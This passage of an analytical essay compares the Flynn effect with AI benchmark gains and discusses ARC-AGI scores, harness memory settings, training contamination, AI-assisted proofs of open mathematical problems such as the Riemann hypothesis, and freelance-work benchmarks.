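Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this check to five data sets. Three were new sets from Dutch tests, including an adult test with results from 1967 and 1999, and two came from earlier studies by other researchers. They concluded that measurement invariance was "untenable". On some subtests, though not all, people from different generations with the same underlying ability could expect different scores. The IQ gains were therefore not simply gains in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Ability may still have risen, but the raw gains are the wrong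 measure of how much.

The check also cannot distinguish a rise in g from anything else that raises every subtest in proportion to its loading, because it only detects changes that affect some subtests more than their loadings predict.

If the gains did come from g, they should be largest on the subtests most closely tied to it, but studies have found conflicting results. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used unusually good data from 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested repeatedly between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose from one generation to the next and dropped whenever a newly standardised version of the test was introduced, so both signs of the Flynn effect appeared in the same children. But the gains didn't strictly follow the subtests' g loadings. Puzzle-like subtests, such as arranging blocks, rose more than their loadings predicted, and verbal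 subtests rose less.

Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because they think people have become better at certain subtests without becoming more intelligent. Others reply that better conditions would produce uneven gains if they let people specialise. A runner who trains for the marathon may get fitter overall and still improve much more at long distances than at sprinting.

Austrian data from 2005 to 2018 come closest to Krakauer's results. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that test scores rose while the correlations between tests weakened. Giangrande and colleagues warn that the strength of the correlations does not translate directly into the average level of g. The strength of the correlations also depends on the loadings and on how much people vary in other respects. The same difficulty arises with G in language models.

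IQ scores have not kept rising everywhere. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* describes a Danish study in which average scores climbed from the early 1960s, peaked in the early 1990s and then declined. Researchers have since reported falling scores in Norway and elsewhere. Diminishing returns from schooling and nutrition could explain why the gains stopped, but not why scores then fell.

Changes in the test don't seem to explain every fall in scores either. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a decline in German students' reasoning scores on a test that did pass the invariance check. There is therefore better evidence that this decline reflects a change in ability than there is for many of the famous gains.

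### Applying the same check to models

The Flynn effect shows that scores can rise a great deal over time without an equal rise in the ability that people take them to measure, and that researchers can test for this. The same check would work for benchmarks. A large model from 2023 and a small one from 2026 might have the same general level, judging by many tests. If the newer model does much better on one famous old benchmark and slightly worse on the others, the old benchmark has become easier for new models, perhaps because of leaked answers or practice on similar questions. Ho and colleagues did a rough version of this check when they compared the benchmarks that developers optimise for with those they do not, and they found only a small difference.

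As with people, the check would miss anything that raised all the scores together. Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that cannot have been in their training data, to see whether general capability also predicts scores on those tasks. But outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model they didn't train.

AI companies train their models for benchmarks, whereas publishers of IQ tests try to keep the questions secret, and no country raises its children mainly to do well on them. This is a reason to trust rising scores less in models than in successive generations of people. But a real rise in ability is much more plausible in models. Human genes barely changed during the twentieth century, while an AI company can replace a whole system within a year with one that is larger and trained differently.

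In people, the general factor also predicts performance at work and in education. There is less evidence of this kind for models. Ho and colleagues used their capability number to predict METR's estimates of how long a software task each model can complete. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. This is encouraging, but both quantities rise with a model's release date, so time alone would produce much of the agreement. Developers also train models for software tasks.

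Researchers who study models have one big advantage over psychologists, who can't give a new test to the schoolchildren of 1950 and have to rely on the tests those children happened to take. Many old models still exist with the same weights they had at release, so anyone with access can write a test today and give it to models from 2020, 2023 and 2026. None of them can have trained on the test, so a steady rise in scores across them would be hard to blame on leaked answers. The rise could still come from practice on similar tasks, unless nobody had thought to train for that kind of test.

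## The ARC-AGI tests, built to separate skill from intelligence

François Chollet tried to design a test that training would not help with. His ARC-AGI series measures how well a system solves unfamiliar problems with as little prior knowledge as possible. It is the closest thing yet to a direct experiment on whether rising scores show intelligence or only practice. AI systems did badly on all three versions at first, but the best ones now pass them all. People who accept the scores still disagree about what they show.

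### From coloured grids to games without instructions

A task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the first grids contain green outlines on a black background, and the rule is to fill completely enclosed spaces with yellow and leave outlines with a gap empty. The tasks need no language or schooling, only ideas people have from early childhood, such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Each task has its own rule, and official scores come from tasks that developers can't see.

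ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but the solver has to combine several rules or carry out several steps. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on a version 1 task and 300 seconds on a version 2 task.

Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover even the aim of the game. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

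The designers tried to make every game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. They rejected a pair as too similar if a single program could solve both games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. They deliberately made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

### How version 3 scores an agent

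In version 3, a system has to win in few moves. For each level it completes,

score = (moves in the human baseline / moves the AI used)².

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves taken by those who completed it. An AI that needs 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can only make up for weaker levels of the same game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. Thinking time between moves is unlimited and doesn't affect the score.

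A model that completes only the first of five levels, using three times as many moves as the baseline, scores (1/3)² × 1/15, or 0.7%, for that game. If it completes all five levels in twice the baseline number of moves, it scores 25%, and halving its moves would take it to 100%. As with exact match in arithmetic, the rule turns steady improvement into a steep rise in score. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* quotes a critic who thought ARC Prize had designed the method to produce low scores. The squared penalty does make poor play look worse, but no scoring rule could give a high score to a model that can't finish the later levels.

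A score of 100% also appears to be well above the human average. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the testers' records that the average person scored 48% on the public games.

### How versions 1 and 2 fell

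The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden version 1 tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize measured 14% for Claude 3.5, the best early result from a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, got 18%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

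ARC Prize attributes the score to reasoning at the time of use, which it says lets a model adapt to new tasks, whereas models without reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. But OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public version 1 tasks. Because both changes were introduced together, the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

Version 2 was initially harder for AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 competition and that the best scored 24%. It describes the year's theme as "refinement loops", in which a program improves its solution to each task over many rounds. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on version 2.

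ARC Prize is sceptical of these scores. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could beat a hidden test without seeing it. A model writes new tasks in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, the hidden ones are so close to something in training that the model hardly needs to adapt. ARC Prize believes this happened with versions 1 and 2, whether or not the developers intended it.

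Their evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and mentions neither the name of the test nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct ARC colours for those numbers and can't be worked out from the numbers alone.

The slip shows that the training data included ARC material. It does not show that Google had generated millions of practice tasks, because the public tasks and their colours had been online since 2019. It also does not show how many points the familiarity was worth. The 2026 competition offers better evidence that practice alone can raise scores a lot. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. That model is thousands of times smaller than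 GPT-3, and it beat the previous year's winning score, though perhaps not on the same tasks.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

When version 3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Scores since then depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game, especially on what it lets the model remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

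| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

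In July, OpenAI pointed out that the test software discarded GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

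Chollet partly accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that software made for the benchmark is off limits but general settings available to every customer are fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

OpenAI's launch material for Astra nevertheless compared its 99.9%, scored with OpenAI's memory handling, with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, scored without it. The improvement is still very large when both models use the same set-up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores without the memory handling are 62.7% and 7.8%. With it, GPT-5.6 would score roughly 30% against Astra's 99.9%, according to an estimate that Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave in *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user kibae.

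The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. Memory also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This surprised the designers, who had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need much more exploration than a person.

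### Passing one version and failing the next

The November table in ARC Prize's *Results* makes it possible to compare the same models across all three versions.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
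| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have the same score on version 1 and nearly the same on version 2, but their scores on version 3 are 70 points apart. The scores on the first two versions gave no reason to expect that gap.

Some of the gap may come from differences in set-up, which the table does not label. The version 3 scores for GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 differ from the standard scores Faisal reports, so they are adapter scores. GPT-5.6's is a standard score. If the weaker models also ran in the standard set-up, better memory would help them. But it would have to help them far more than it helped GPT-5.6 to bring Inkling's 2.6% close to 72.4%.

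The results fit ARC Prize's suspicion that models can pass versions 1 and 2 largely through practice on similar puzzles. But they don't prove it, because version 3 also requires exploration and a memory for long sequences of moves. A model could lack those abilities and still have solved the earlier puzzles without relying on such practice. It is safer to conclude that a score above 90% on version 1 is weak evidence of how a model will perform on an unfamiliar game. The leading models' success on all three versions is better evidence of breadth than any one of their scores.

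### Quick learning or well-chosen practice

Astra met the criterion the test's makers set in April, when they wrote that a system would beat version 3 once it matched human action efficiency on hidden games it had not seen before. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, because players gain experience of a new game by making moves, and Astra needed fewer moves than people did.

Astra's notes also look like learning. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two mechanisms. In a separate trial where it could run code, it began tu93 by writing a program to navigate the maze. It then added programs for combat and for the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the results. These tools gave it an advantage over the human testers, so the trial helps show how Astra works but isn't a fair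 comparison with people.

On the other hand, a model that finishes a game in few moves may have practised a great deal beforehand. Because the game signals when a level is complete, success can be checked automatically, and developers could generate thousands of similar games for reinforcement learning. ARC Prize's researchers had warned in *ARC-AGI-3* about agents trained on many artificial imitations of its games. A commenter in kibae's thread quotes Chollet as recalling, after Astra's release, that he had predicted a leading model would saturate the test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. It took about half that time, which he described as progress "about 2x faster than I anticipated".

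The statement does not settle whether OpenAI targeted the test, and no direct public evidence shows that it did. Sanders wrote that OpenAI had not tuned its test software to the benchmark "at all", but this claim is about the software, not Astra's training. The indirect evidence is mixed. Buntz (2026) writes in *R&D World* that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index of capabilities, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A model that had become much better at learning in general might have scored higher. But OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which has nothing to do with games.

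Earlier models may also have been closer to success than their scores suggested. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it has seen, and use it to plan. The software raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. So the model could already do the separate steps but didn't routinely combine them on its own. If Astra learned to do so in training, the gain could be useful well beyond these games, even if OpenAI trained it on games.

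According to eWeek's summary, Chollet responds to such results by arguing that the intelligence lies with the people who build the software. A test by ARC Prize gives his view some support. It ran Claude Opus 4.6 with software that Duke University researchers had developed using three of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game outside those three, but the score on another stayed at 0%. A method that people devise for some games may fail on others, so it matters whether the model or the engineer found it.

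The newest competition entries are hard to classify as showing either skill or intelligence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on version 3's public leaderboard with an openly available model, running offline on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, without ever training its weights on the test games. This is learning during the game by any ordinary standard, but Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices aimed specifically at these tests.

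In their April paper, ARC Prize's researchers claimed that AI models reason well only in fields that their training covers and that offer exact feedback. Either Astra's training covered something very like the hidden games, or that claim is out of date. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what OpenAI trained on. A new set of games in an unfamiliar format would help, if ARC Prize tested existing models on it before any developer could train for it.

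### What it costs to play

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or about $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 hidden games in the set that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. That is about 19 times the cost of a successful human attempt. The standard run cost more, at about $475 a game.

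ARC Prize also considers energy alone. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a whole session uses about 0.6 cents of electricity. This compares the running cost of a brain with a retail price that also covers computers, buildings and staff, which makes the gap look enormous.

Astra is still far less efficient than a person if the definition of intelligence counts energy or money, but more efficient if it counts experience of the new task. The first comparison may not hold for long, because the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall.

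### Better tests or moving goalposts

ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Knoop, quoted by TNW, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4. To critics, this looks like the experts' familiar trick of announcing a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, citing as an example ten requirements that Gary Marcus named in a bet.

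Once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is better, and developers have had time to practise for it. Replacing the test doesn't change its purpose, just as a teacher who sets a new exam every year isn't moving the goalposts. That charge would be fair if ARC Prize had promised to recognise general intelligence at 100% and then gone back on its promise. But ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score would not be proof of general intelligence. Its definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, also goes far beyond games with fixed rules.

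However, the designers choose tasks that current models fail, so a low score at launch is partly built in. The tests are therefore fair evidence only if passing them counts in AI's favour, as it does when ARC Prize describes Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization". Successive versions have also lasted less time. Version 1 lasted about five years before o3, version 2 little more than a year and version 3 less than six months. This could be explained by models adapting better to new tasks, or by companies learning to train for each new version as soon as it appeared.

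Who can do the tasks matters more than how many versions of the test there are. Ordinary people can do the tasks in all three versions without preparation, so a model's failure suggested that it lacked something people have. According to Faisal, ARC Prize wants version 4, planned for early 2027, to measure an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. If untrained members of the public can do those tasks, version 4 will make the same comparison as the earlier versions. If only unusually inventive people can, a model could fail and still be as intelligent as most people, and the critics would be right that the goalposts had moved.

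## Open mathematical problems and paid work as tests

Many problems in mathematics have no known solution, so solving them calls for new ideas. Nobody can train a model on a solution that doesn't exist yet, so a model that solves an open problem has not simply recalled the answer. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems. Freelance work is almost the opposite kind of test, because people have done similar jobs many times before and no program can check whether an animation or a floor plan is good. AI systems have also improved a lot at this work, but even the best still fail at most of it.

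### What solving an open problem rules out

The training data can't have contained the solution to an open problem, but it can have contained the techniques the solution uses. Published papers contain thousands of techniques, and some problems need only an untried combination of them. Mathematicians have become well known for such combinations, so finding one is an achievement, though a smaller one than inventing a technique.

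A system can also succeed by trying a great many things. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the work took about 88 hours and 130 billion tokens. A mathematician who thought in words at three tokens a second, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 6,000 years to get through that many tokens.

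The agents must still have been far better than chance at choosing what to try. If a proof involves 50 decisions with ten sensible options each, there are 10^50 possible routes, and 130 billion tokens would cover almost none of them.

They didn't have to be right often, though, because the proof checker Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

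P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% for 10,000 attempts and over 99% for 50,000. The checker discards the failures, and the public sees only the proof. A system with rather poor judgement could therefore solve a hard problem with enough computation.

Some problems suit this approach better than others. In July, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about systems of polynomials, with a single counterexample. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thinks the main lesson is that polynomials are too numerous for people to search through without a computer's help. Three results from later in the year are harder to dismiss this way.

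### Three results from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

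On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, having run it through several independent checkers and confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis.

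*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps. The hard step is to prove an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes that holds throughout long stretches of very large numbers. A zero to the right of the critical line would contradict that bound. The zeta function's symmetry pairs zeros on the two sides, so there can't be any to the left either.

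In his announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to apply them, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude proposed repeating one advanced construction about √X times to handle a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

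The *invariant subspace problem* is about linear operators, which are rules that turn vectors into other vectors. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator keeps at least one line in place, meaning that vectors on the line stay on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum physics, also keeps some closed subspace in place, apart from zero and the whole space.

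On 14 November, an internal Anthropic model proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no, by constructing an operator with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace. The paper is five pages long. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers then confirmed the argument and helped improve the writing.

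Copying the literature could easily have misled the model. In 2013, two mathematicians announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when a gap turned up. Go Check Yourself notes in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that two preprints from 2023 also argue for yes. However, mathematicians had known since the 1980s that the answer is no in Banach spaces, which are more general, so "no" was a reasonable guess but difficult to prove.

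The proof builds on recent work. Nine days before finishing, Claude read a construction that OpenAI had published in October for an easier problem, about subspaces kept in place by every operator that commutes with the given one. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. But any such projection picks out a subspace that the operator keeps in place, which a counterexample must not have. Claude instead joined copies of one block through small perturbations. The proof therefore recombines existing ideas, but with a change that the harder problem required.

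The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was a conjecture about 3-SAT, a logic problem. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that mention up to three variables each. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis said that no method could avoid exponential growth, so that for some fixed δ > 0

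time needed ≥ 2^(δn) for large n.

At that rate, doubling the number of variables squares the running time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI released its own AI-generated refutation on 26 October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

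### Doing more with less

We can infer little about the ideas in Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean code from their length, even though it looks terrible by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues, for whom intelligence means doing "more with less". Lean needs every detail spelled out, including whole theories that human authors cite in a line. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September Claude turned the human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code nearly as long as Alpöge's.

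The Riemann proof also shrank quickly. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting code that the final theorem did not use, but could remove only about 8%. They also found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the tools for it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. By Jay's rough conversion, that is under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

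Claude helped to find a much shorter proof, but only after helping to produce an enormous one. A readable account is still unfinished. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page working guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

The counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture does much better by this standard. Its formal version has only 3,753 lines, though it can use results already in Mathlib, Lean's library of verified mathematics. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a self-contained walkthrough of the counterexample. The 3-SAT result falls in between. People were able to simplify the argument almost at once, so it evidently contained a compact idea, even if the first proof was longer than necessary.

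Krakauer and colleagues, however, want economy in the system that produces a proof, and an uneconomical system can still produce a short one. In August, an unreleased version of Claude improved a lower bound related to the zeta function's zeros, and Anthropic reports that this took 31 million output tokens. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. If so, Claude reached a good idea after a long search that used a lot of computation. A person may reach one after ten years of failed attempts, and we don't usually think less of the idea because of them.

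### How much credit the model deserves

Gary Marcus, who had made the case against general intelligence in *Nature* in the spring, called the Riemann proof amazing but thought people were drawing the wrong lesson from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He also stresses that the method relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which has over two million lines and took many people years to build, and that medicine has nothing like it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which used brute force impressively but did not generalise to much else.

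Marcus is right about the human guidance, and it makes the Riemann proof weaker evidence of Claude's ability than the headlines suggested. When a strong mathematician and a model succeed together, we can't tell what the model could have done with a weaker partner. The August result is more informative because the person who prompted Claude was not a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to it. The 3-SAT algorithm and the invariant subspace proof, which Anthropic released after Marcus wrote, also relied much less on human guidance.

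His point about Mathlib is less convincing. Alpöge's code was about seven times as long as the whole library, and much of it developed established theories that Mathlib lacked. Mathlib gave Alpöge and Claude a starting point and a trustworthy statement of the problem, but they still had to build most of the tools.

The Deep Blue comparison and the value of OpenAI's October proofs as evidence both depend on how the developers trained their models. Released Claude models also write software and do freelance projects. But Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that Alpöge used an unreleased version. Outsiders don't know how much of that version's training was mathematics.

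Another objection is that a proof nobody understands has little value. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can grasp and share them. Proving a theorem used to require some grasp of the ideas that made it true, and readers could check the proof without trusting someone else. Formal code can establish that a theorem is true while giving readers very little insight into why, and little ability to check it for themselves. Blumberg made a similar complaint about the Jacobian result, saying "you want to learn something from the answer".

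This is a serious criticism of 17 million unexplained lines as a contribution to mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether the model understood anything, because it shows only that we don't understand them. Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that other mathematicians took decades to prove, and nobody concluded that he lacked insight. Still, someone who understands a subject can normally explain it, so if a model produced correct proofs but could never explain them, we would have some reason to doubt that it understood them. The invariant subspace proof gives us little reason for that doubt, since mathematicians can follow it.

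Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much larger conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods should extend to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He also answers the worry that successes look more impressive than they are if AI systems attempt hundreds of famous problems and solve only the few that happen to suit them. He replies that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

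Naming a problem in advance protects against selecting it afterwards, but the problem may still have been easier for machines than people thought. As recently as July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Their surprise shows that they had underestimated AI, but not which of its abilities they had underestimated.

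Yudkowsky and Marcus agree more than their tone suggests, since both think the method's reach depends on having a reliable test. Marcus thinks this limits it largely to mathematics, while Yudkowsky thinks some of the most dangerous tasks can be reliably tested. Neither claim establishes what happens on tasks without a reliable test.

### Freelance projects without an answer key

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this with what the professional delivered, and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is

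automation rate = projects judged at least as good as the professional's / all projects.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about a hundred projects.

The scoring is all or nothing, so a video with one bad scene counts the same as an empty file. This makes scores rise more steeply than the quality of the work, as exact-match scoring does in arithmetic. If each project had 20 requirements and an agent met each one independently with probability q, it would complete the project with probability q^20. A score of 2.5% would then correspond to q = 0.83, and a score of 41.3% to q = 0.96. On these invented assumptions, the agents went from missing one requirement in six to missing one in 23. This is a smaller change than the sixteenfold rise in the score, but it is still a large improvement,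 and it turns work a client could not use into work they can.

Repeated attempts also help much less here than in mathematics. If a system gets a proof right once in 10,000 attempts, Lean can identify the correct one, but an agent that makes 10,000 versions of an animation has to choose which to deliver, so the extra attempts help only if it can recognise a good one. A gain on the Remote Labor Index is therefore in one respect better evidence of competence than a solved conjecture, even though the individual projects are far easier.

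Doing better on the games in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't always mean doing better at paid work, either. In the results Anthropic published with Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game, scored about 21% on the index, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 did slightly worse than Astra on those games, in the set-up with better memory, but completed about twice as many freelance projects.

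### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, which is partly why they do not infer broad superiority from AI's successes in mathematics and programming. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think that changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how fast it affects the world.

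Automatic rewards would explain such a gap, because a program can grade a million attempted proofs overnight, while grading as many architectural drawings would take many architects.

The Remote Labor Index figures only partly support the argument. The table compares the index with two tests that a developer can check against an answer key. The last column uses odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) because a rise from 2% to 4% is a very different achievement from a rise from 50% to 52%.

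| Test | Earlier best score | Score in November 2026 | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% | 39 | 27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (early 2025) | 74.2% | 66 | 33 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% | 72 | 72 |

Freelance work has fallen further behind ARC-AGI-2 in both points and odds. It has also fallen behind Humanity's Last Exam in points, but its odds rose nearly as much in 13 months as the exam's did in almost two years. These comparisons are imperfect because the later exam score was obtained with tools, and the ARC competition limited how much computation entrants could use. The gap in points will also have to shrink once the verifiable tests reach 100%, whatever happens to freelance work, so it's a poor long-run measure.

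It is safer to say that AI performs much better on verifiable tasks than on others, and that it is improving quickly on both. If the targeting version of the artefact view were right, performance would stay nearly flat on tasks that developers have not targeted, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% counts against it.

A defender can reply that developers did aim at freelance work. Anthropic reports its score on the index, and clients pay for this kind of work, so developers have good reason to train for it. They can do so even though the work is open-ended, because human raters, or another model with a list of requirements, can reward good designs, and parts of a project are easy to check automatically. Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the 2025 failures were basic, such as corrupt files and missing pieces. A developer could train a model to avoid these without improving its taste.

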